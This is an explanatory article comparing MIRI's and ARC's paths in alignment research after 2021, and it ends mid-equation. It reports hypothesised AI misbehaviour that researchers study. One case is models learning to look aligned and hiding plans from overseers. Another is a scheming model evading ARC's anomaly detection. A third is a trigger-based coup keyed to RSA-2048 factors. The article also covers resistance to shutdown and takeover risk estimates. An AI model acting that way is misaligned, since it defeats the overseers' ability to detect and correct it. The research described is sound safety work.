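# How MIRI and the Alignment Research Center took different paths after 2021

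## MIRI, Paul Christiano and the founding of the Alignment Research Center

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are American nonprofits that work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Both men think that badly aligned AI could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. For years they have disagreed about whether methods close to today's can prevent it.

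After 2021, Christiano helped start independent testing of AI models, worked in the US government, and in 2026 joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. MIRI scaled back its technical research and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including science, strategy and persuasion.

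### MIRI up to 2020

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is nearly the opposite of its present aim. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into it, he decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to the question of how to make such a system safe for people. The word "alignment" came into use for that question only about ten years later.

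Between 2006 and 2012 the institute mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community website LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference to Singularity University after the 2012 summit, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2013 it took its current name and shifted its focus to mathematics.

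The mathematical programme was called agent foundations. An AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It can be wrong about itself, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Textbook theory instead treats a decision-maker much like a chess player, who sits outside the game and affects it only by moving pieces. MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning and choice that would cover AI systems before anyone built a powerful one. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" as some of its most interesting public work that year. Garrabrant's framework derives the boundary between agent and environment from how one chooses to divide up a situation, rather than taking it as given.

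Nate Soares is the main author of most of the agent foundations agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. He was a software engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. He joined MIRI soon afterwards and succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director in May 2015 (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). Malo Bourgon had joined in 2012, just after a master's degree in engineering, and managed much of the institute's daily work as chief operating officer. In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. MIRI said it made the change partly to recognize how the two had long divided the work.

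In 2017, funding and progress in AI made MIRI's leaders more worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second, engineering-heavy research programme. Developers produce today's AI models by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs score well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and it is hard to understand. Soares hoped to find a practical way to build AI without gradient descent, so that its makers could follow its reasoning. MIRI kept most of the work private by default, so outsiders can't easily judge how close it came to this goal.

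### Christiano's methods of supervision

Christiano pursued what he called prosaic alignment, which means aligning advanced AI built by scaling up existing machine-learning methods, without new insight into intelligence. He completed a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). The OpenAI Foundation now credits him with having led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021, which slightly simplifies his role there.

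Christiano's best-known contribution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It relies on the fact that people often find it easier to judge an output than to produce one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human feedback to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. A second neural network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a total reward R. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B was e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)), so if A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The system then practised to raise its predicted reward, and the contractors compared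 new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to define with a hand-written scoring rule. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the idea had a long history. They made it practical for large neural networks by reducing the feedback needed to less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

RLHF developed alongside a more general idea of Christiano's, the approval-directed agent, which picks each action by estimating how highly its overseer would rate it after considering it at length. It resembles a sales assistant who asks before each step whether the manager would approve after a few hours' thought, rather than one told to raise sales by whatever works. Christiano argued that an approval-directed agent would fail less severely. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent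 becomes slack, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good both to itself and to the overseer, so a weak overseer limits what it can do. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, Christiano chose the post on approval-directed agents as his favourite piece of his own writing, but admitted that he had not understood where the difficulties lay when he wrote it.

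Both ideas stop working when the person can no longer tell good work from bad. Christiano proposed iterated amplification to address this. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current AI, and combines their replies into an answer. The AI then learns to produce that combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with better copies. An editor can similarly handle a thousand-page manuscript by giving the chapters to assistants and working from their reports, but in amplification each assistant in the next round is roughly as good as the editor and assistants together were in the last.

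*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the procedure on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved cases. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up real questions, such as those about economic policy, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. It showed that the training loop is stable, but not that it produces a trustworthy adviser.

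### The disagreement

Christiano expected that such methods could be improved step by step, with the overseers growing stronger along with the systems they oversaw. In *Prize for probable problems* he wrote that he was still exploring his approach, and invited people to show him that it would meet obstacles nobody could overcome. His hope rested partly on tools for checking what goes on inside a network, about which he was more optimistic than MIRI, according to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. It also rested on his view, given in an interview with Bergal (2019), that there was as yet no good evidence for a confidently pessimistic position, and that people who were not yet worried might well become so as AI approached human level. He would change his mind based on how future systems behaved, in particular whether they became deceptive and how they responded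 to simple oversight.

MIRI expected the methods to fail once systems became much more capable than their overseers. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine thousands of decent people who each work for one day, pass messages by rule, and together complete a piece of engineering that none of them understands. Their decency would not shape the result, because none of them could tell what it was for. He argued that a large team of well-behaved AI copies would have the same problem. Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular pressures in training. He planned to build weak systems free of those pressures and then combine them in ways that added none.

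Yudkowsky's other main objection was that unwanted behavior is hard to check for. It is easy to confirm that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but very hard to confirm that it does nothing else, such as sending out a hidden radio signal. A system trained on what people can see may therefore also do things they don't notice. He thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem, but that an AI capable of it would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach. He was relying instead on an overseer that was smarter than the system and could see its reasoning, and on ways to find in advance the situations in which a system would behave badly. He said that if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

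Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to a surprising extent about what the problems were, but disagreed about how hard they were and what else one might do. Christiano thought that agent foundations put off the central difficulties, and that giving up large-scale machine learning altogether would be a very serious handicap. Yudkowsky did not believe that amplification worked, yet he recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use. The disagreement did not divide neatly by institution either. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, spent much of 2020 comparing eleven alignment proposals, most of them in Christiano's prosaic tradition. Each side published fuller arguments between 2021 and 2023, which grew out of these exchanges.

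### December 2020 to April 2021

MIRI's attempt to do without gradient descent ended first. Soares wrote in the institute's strategy update of 21 December 2020 that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the theory was flawed. The decision was partly about speed, because he thought the field was working to a deadline and that research too slow to affect the first human-level systems was better dropped.

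MIRI was not held back by a lack of money. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker for which Christiano was also a technical adviser by 2021. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and the institute listed several possible futures without choosing one. It did not move towards Christiano's position. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals too, and expected their next work to look unlike what was popular elsewhere. MIRI turned to policy and public communication only in 2023. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, later called the research push the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

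This outcome fits Christiano's warning that working without large-scale machine learning is a handicap, but it is weak evidence that he was right, because Soares could not say what had gone wrong. It is not evidence that prosaic methods would succeed.

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. Several other people left around the same time, and when readers of his Q&A asked whether there was a common cause, he declined to speak for the others. He said he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and he did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving had not departed and left him managing the alignment team. He acknowledged that the timing was not entirely a coincidence. Many of the people he used to talk to had gone, and because safety work at the company was already in upheaval, it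 felt like a good moment to change his team's management, though he said this might have been a rationalisation. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply alignment techniques to the most advanced models.

In *Announcing the alignment research center*, published on 27 April, Christiano (2021) wrote that he was now working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit for "intent alignment", his term for getting a model to try to do what people want. ARC was then one person doing theory. He saw a good chance that the work would bring large improvements within a few years, and a good chance that leading laboratories would adopt them. He planned to look for an algorithm that laboratories could use straight away and that would leave them better prepared for harder problems later. He gave about even odds that anyone could devise an algorithm that looked, on paper, as if it should simply work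 for powerful systems. He said most people around him thought this unlikely but were glad to see him try.

After leaving OpenAI to work on theory, Christiano continued to focus on machine learning. By 2021 he believed he had a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification, and his new project started from those limits. In its early 2022 notice *ARC is hiring!*, the Alignment Research Center said it was looking for strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models turned out to work inside. The center also says it is motivated by the concern that modern techniques would lead to severe misalignment on large enough computers and datasets. MIRI could have agreed with that claim, but Christiano treated it as defining a research problem that a small team might solve.

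In early 2022, ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and planned to hire one or two more. Two of Christiano's former OpenAI colleagues later took on much of the work he had begun. Beth Barnes built up ARC's programme for testing AI models, and Jacob Hilton led its theoretical research while Christiano was in government.

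## How each side reasoned from its view of alignment to a plan

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued online in late 2021, and MIRI published the transcripts. The next year, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* listed Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can. Christiano answered with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

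### What both accepted

Christiano accepted much of the case that AI is dangerous. He wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that experts might not agree about the threat until such systems existed. He expected AI to go from affecting the world greatly to transforming it within years, perhaps months. He agreed that many safety projects make no progress on the key difficulties, that training a system to earn a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time.

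Neither man thought the world could easily decide not to build powerful AI. Christiano noted that governments have often failed at this kind of coordination even when the stakes were clear and the pressure to defect was much smaller. They disagreed mainly about how much people could learn and do before AI became able to take over.

### MIRI's route to a halt

Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would have accepted a powerful AI that carried out one enormous engineering task, as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He also thought alignment was possible in principle. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he doubted that anyone would work out its contents soon enough.

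Yudkowsky argued that developers would have to get alignment right the first time they built a system able to kill everyone, because a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. They can learn from failures in weaker systems, much as aircraft became safe partly because investigators could examine crashes and change the next design. But he thought their time was limited. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. A cautious developer therefore could not stop at building a weak, safe system. It would have to use AI for what he called a pivotal act, something big enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous system. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models, though he said he was not proposing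 it. Any system able to do that would itself be dangerous, so developers would have to align it correctly on the first try.

Next, he argued that current methods do not determine what a system ends up wanting. Developers have to train it where its mistakes are harmless, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions where they are not. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes, yet people did not come to want that, and they invented contraception once they were able to. More generally, he argued that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may behave well throughout training and so never be corrected. He concluded that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment would.

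Yudkowsky thought the obvious remedies would fail too. Human raters make predictable errors, so a system that learns from their ratings, as in RLHF, learns the errors along with the preferences. With better tools for reading a network, developers might discover that a model was planning to kill people, but they still wouldn't know how to build a strong model that wasn't. If they used such a tool to penalize those plans during training, they would partly be teaching the model to hide them. MIRI had also tried and failed to specify an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown.

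Third, Yudkowsky believed that nearly all the people doing the research picked problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish. He argued that the field could not tell real progress from false, so another billion dollars would mostly buy noise. He had made a partial exception for Christiano in late 2021, saying that Christiano's ideas were all wrong but at least foundational, and that with ten more people like him something might go right.

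In 2022 these three steps had not yet led to a campaign for a halt, or to much of a plan at all. When someone asked Yudkowsky how he would direct the field's researchers, he said he did not know. He spoke of preparing for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that would show his picture of the situation was wrong. On April Fools' Day 2022 he proposed that people try to "die with dignity", which meant improving the odds of survival a little without expecting to survive. A MIRI colleague later explained that the title was partly a joke but the pessimism was sincere. The degree of pessimism varied within the institute. When the same colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers about a year earlier, only five replied, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 66% to 98%.

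*AGI Ruin* argues against relying on restraint. Yudkowsky wrote that if every large developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI's leaders saw a better chance that governments would act, and in 2023 they made that exception, an international halt, their aim. So the step from "alignment research is failing" to "only stopping helps" depends on a political judgment as well as a technical one, because pessimism about research favours a halt only if the halt is more likely to succeed.

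Christiano had raised this point in 2022 while defending ordinary policy. He objected that Yudkowsky seemed to expect more from a laboratory using overwhelming AI power to restrict computers than from governments restricting them by law. Christiano wrote that such a law would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that it still seemed much more likely than survival was by Yudkowsky's overall estimate. MIRI has since moved closer to Christiano's view on this question.

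The most doubtful step in the technical part of the argument is from "there is only one critical attempt" to "little that people learn beforehand will help". Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, and he accused Yudkowsky of conflating them. He argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to fix them, and can work on theoretical questions that don't require a dangerous system.

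Yudkowsky replied in his list that he expected a system to learn to look aligned in order to deceive its makers. He guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear only after this problem, when the evidence had become unreliable. He thought some would appear only once a system could overpower its operators, and that a toy version would teach people little. Christiano answered that researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker systems. He said that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whether or not there are other problems, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the others.

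The two also disagreed about comparing AI training to evolution. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he wrote, people would quite likely have both traits across today's range of behaviour, though the method might break down far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky defended the comparison because evolution is the one known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. One case is enough to show that training can fail to instil the intended goal, but not that it almost always will, particularly when nobody was steering the process. MIRI's failure to specify an agent that accepts shutdown is also limited evidence because, as Christiano pointed out, a small institute would fail at most of the problems that established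 sciences solve routinely. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports a serious risk much better than it supports near-certainty.

### Christiano's route to research and testing

Christiano expected failures to show up in weaker systems first. He argued that developers train models continuously as their abilities rise, so they don't need to keep a system aligned through one huge jump in ability. He also doubted that a very capable system would stay hidden among weaker-looking ones, because training rewards impressive work and so selects against systems that hold back.

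He then argued that people could use the time this gives them. He expected AI systems to suggest research ideas, find flaws in them and propose repairs well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double that pace, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. People would still have to judge the results, but in nearly every technical field checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

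This is also why Christiano saw no need for a pivotal act. He thought aligned systems could lower the danger in several smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow. Governments and companies could respond to the evidence as it came in. On this view, research that solves only part of the problem is still useful, and so are measurements of how dangerous current systems are.

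Christiano had estimated the value of such research in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He supposed that a good understanding of the problem might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Few people worked on it, so one more person might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, lowering the risk by 1 in 20,000. He called that a good deal when the whole future is at stake. His estimate assumes that research can reduce the risk, which Yudkowsky denied.

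Christiano chose to work on cases in which almost every factor made alignment harder, although he expected much of humanity's chance of survival to come from easier cases. He could therefore base his research on pessimistic assumptions without sharing Yudkowsky's overall pessimism.

His argument depends on the period of useful warnings lasting long enough. The two men had spent much of their late-2021 exchange on whether it would. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money.

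Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but thought they might have very little effect. He argued that a small change in an AI's design can make a very large difference in what it does. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows without limit at 1.001 times. Chimpanzee brains closely resemble human ones, but humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees made no progress toward it. An AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, while one that can conceal all of it has a reason to act. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to slow the spread of intermediate AI, so the economy might grow at 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

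On chimpanzees, Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas developers are, so they will find and sell useful abilities as early as they can. Yudkowsky thought this only showed that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it would develop smoothly. He was right about this gap, but his own examples show only that sudden jumps are possible, not how common they are in an industry where many rich companies are looking for the next improvement.

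Even if progress is gradual, AI assistants still have to be both useful and safe for a while. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the main difficulty was stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. Yudkowsky doubted that people could trust such a system's advice anyway. He argued that a plan good enough to save the world would depend on facts its human readers did not know, so they could not check it. Christiano replied that checking is generally easier than inventing. Alignment may be an exception, since the two men's unresolved dispute over iterated amplification suggests that experts can't always tell a good alignment plan from a bad one.

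The political step is weaker still, and Christiano made much of the case against it himself. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. He agreed that the world might react to a recognised danger in a totally unproductive way. People may also misread the early signs. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI avoids whatever its operators would notice and dislike, and they probably take this as good news. Christiano's plan needs both the institutional and the scientific work to go reasonably well. He conceded that the lack of pressure to solve alignment makes the institutional problem "vastly harder", but insisted that ordinary research can still make progress on the scientific one.

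### Christiano's estimates in 2023

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano's estimate of the risk as 10–20% and Yudkowsky's as apparently above 90%. Soon afterwards, Christiano published separate figures for several outcomes because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome" and meant different things by it. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* (2023) reproduces and charts these figures, in which "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

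| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from still smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other causes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

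The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The 11% in the second row is part of the 22% in the first, and both count toward the 46%. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, not everyone. He thought many people might survive a takeover because AI systems might care about humans at least a little.

News reports have often quoted Christiano as giving a 50% chance of doom. The nearest figure in his list is 46%, and 24 of those 46 percentage points cover outcomes without an AI takeover, such as wars fought with new weapons and societies that lock themselves into a terrible future while they still control their AI systems. The "50%" therefore measures a different risk from Yudkowsky's estimate of death by misaligned AI.

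In the discussion of his estimates, Christiano also put the chance of takeover by systems humans build at roughly 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define. Still, the gap shows why he thought the work worthwhile, because he expected ordinary precautions by companies, researchers and governments to remove more than two thirds of that risk.

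He said readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his day job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Neither man could test his estimate of catastrophe, so they looked for a disagreement that would be settled sooner. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025.

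The forecasting site Metaculus then put a similar event at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and said at least 16%. Christiano began at 4%, then looked through ten years of past problems and found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave final estimates of below 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem. By then he was treating the disagreement as a bet for credibility rather than money.

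Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, 2025). OpenAI ran it for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Google's model got the same score and solved the same five problems (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). Christiano had said on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge the matter on the 2025 contest alone. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest under his rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not occur in these two results.

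To see how much this favours Yudkowsky, divide the probability he gave to the result by the probability Christiano gave it:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This likelihood ratio means the result should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who began at even odds between the two forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky's way of forecasting by 2 to 1, or about 67%. A reader who began at 9 to 1 for Christiano should still favour him by 9 to 2, or about 82%. Two is the smallest ratio their words allow, since Yudkowsky said "at least" 16% and Christiano "below" 8%, but Christiano settled on it before the result. He called it one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have been much weaker, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. The ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Moving someone from even odds to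 100 to 1 would take about seven independent results as strong as the actual one.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad may have revealed unusually little about AI progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed. This makes the gold medal weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't change who made the better forecast.

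Christiano had also said in advance that losing might lead him to raise his chance of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Faster progress would leave less time for the research and policy his plan depends on. But the forecast did not test whether training can give a system the right goals. Christiano even thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

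Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for other bets, including on events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky said he could hardly name anything in the next five years to which he gave a 75% chance and Christiano gave 25%. Christiano thought this should count against Yudkowsky. He argued that if twenty years of evidence really supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should produce better predictions than other people's.

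## ARC's theoretical research

Christiano's policy of assuming that almost everything makes alignment hard shaped ARC's first project. ARC looked for a way to train an AI to tell its overseers the truth even if it understood a situation much better than they did. In December 2021 ARC published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a report on this problem, which it considers central to alignment. "Latent" knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but may not include in its answers.

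### Eliciting latent knowledge

The standard example, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also uses, is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A machine-learning system, the predictor, is excellent at forecasting what the cameras will show over the next hour. It sometimes forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, and sometimes because a thief will take it and tamper with the cameras. People who see only the forecast can't tell which. But the predictor has to account for the thief's actions to get the picture right, so the information should be somewhere among its internal numbers.

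ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious way is to have people answer the question for many scenes and train the reporter to give the same answers. A reporter that answers from the predictor's information about the scene would do well at this, but so would one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the cameras. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that both reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training does not favor the honest one.

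Mistakes by the human judges make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and clever tampering fools them in 50. The honest reporter matches their labels in 9,950 scenes and the imitator matches them in all 10,000, so training favours the imitator. More careful labelling helps only with tampering that people can detect. This problem is close to Yudkowsky's objection that a system trained on human ratings learns the raters' errors. ARC accepted the objection and looked for a training method that would avoid the problem.

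In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposed ELK algorithms. New entries had to overcome any counterexamples the organisers had already posted to the same idea, according to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. One winner was Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC's research. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The prizes rewarded promising ideas, and ELK remained an open problem.

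### Heuristic arguments and anomaly detection

ARC next looked for explanations of a network's behaviour that didn't depend on human labels. It released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on a problem it then considered central to its approach to ELK. The presumption of independence is a way of estimating a quantity without proof, by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

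Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near a billion has about a 1 in 21 chance of being prime. If the chance is independent for the number two higher, both are prime about once in 430 cases. Adding up such chances over all numbers gives infinity, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. The argument is only heuristic. Applied to numbers that differ by one, it would wrongly predict infinitely many pairs of primes, because it ignores the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. Taking that fact into account corrects the estimate. ARC expects that whenever a heuristic argument gives a badly wrong answer, there is a better argument that accounts for the error.

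ARC once described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a neural network do, with formal verification, which proves that a program has some property. ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it is looking for, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use them to make predictions.

One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would collect scenes in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras, and find an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond. In those scenes, the explanation depends on the diamond being there. Later, an alarm would go off whenever the cameras showed a diamond for some other reason. The same alarm might detect a model that had behaved well throughout training and then turned against its operators. Developers would need only a test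 of whether the usual explanation still applies, rather than a reporter that answers every question honestly.

David Matolcsi did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and came to doubt that this could work. He explained why in three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. The second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots for the diamond, and an AI guard that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason absent from the training scenes, so the alarm may go off even though the guard did its job. Matolcsi expected such false alarms whenever a thief used a somewhat different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He also doubted that the alarm would catch a scheming model,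 because such a model would behave well in training and later attack for the same reason, to gain power.

ARC's idea for telling tampering from honest work was to delete half of the AI's actions from its plan and check whether two cameras still agree. If the AI was tampering with both cameras, one now shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. If it was honestly guarding the diamond, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras still agree. Matolcsi thought this clever but found cases in which it fails. A guard may have to protect the cameras from a thief who is tampering with them, and deleting half of that guard's actions also makes the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

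Outside researchers have tried simpler forms of anomaly detection. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the techniques might already be useful in low-stakes settings. ARC's own version cannot yet be tested. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

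### Estimating rare failures

ARC also hoped to use explanations to estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in tests. Suppose developers can test a model only 10,000 times, and it never does anything catastrophic. They would get this result about 90% of the time if the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 per run, and almost always if it were 1 in a trillion. The difference matters for a model that will run billions of times. A rare failure may also become common when conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

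ARC's first empirical paper, summarised in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), tested several estimation methods on a small version of the problem. The researchers used one- to four-layer transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular, very unlikely token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction for what comes next.

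In *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC's own method, loosely based on the presumption of independence, did worse than importance sampling, as Matolcsi pointed out. Importance sampling means trying inputs on which the rare event is more likely, then correcting the result for that choice. It still relies on running the model and counting what happens. Matolcsi liked the paper but called it a negative result for ARC's approach. The method was a simple first attempt, so its failure is only weak evidence of what a better one could do.

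Matolcsi also recalled an old example of Christiano's that even a good estimator would struggle with. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, so it can recognise when humans have enough computing power to find them, and then attempt a coup. Its developers don't know the factors either, so any set of test inputs they describe has only an astronomically small probability of containing them, and the estimator can't distinguish such a small risk from noise. ARC agreed that its basic method would not handle this.

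### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, ARC had no general standard for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. That year it chose to compare its methods with random sampling. ARC conjectures that there is always a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's behaviour from its internal workings, without assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

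Let M be a type of network and θ its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network turns each input x into a number M_θ(x), which might be 1 if a separate program classifies the network's action as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the average output over random inputs, E[M_θ(x)], which in this example is the probability of a catastrophe.

Sampling estimates it by running the network on n random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n. To get the error down to a fraction ε of the standard deviation, one needs 1/ε² runs, so an ε of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs and an ε of 0.001 takes a million. In its basic form, the principle asserts that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ a short explanation π, such that for any target error ε:

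(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)]

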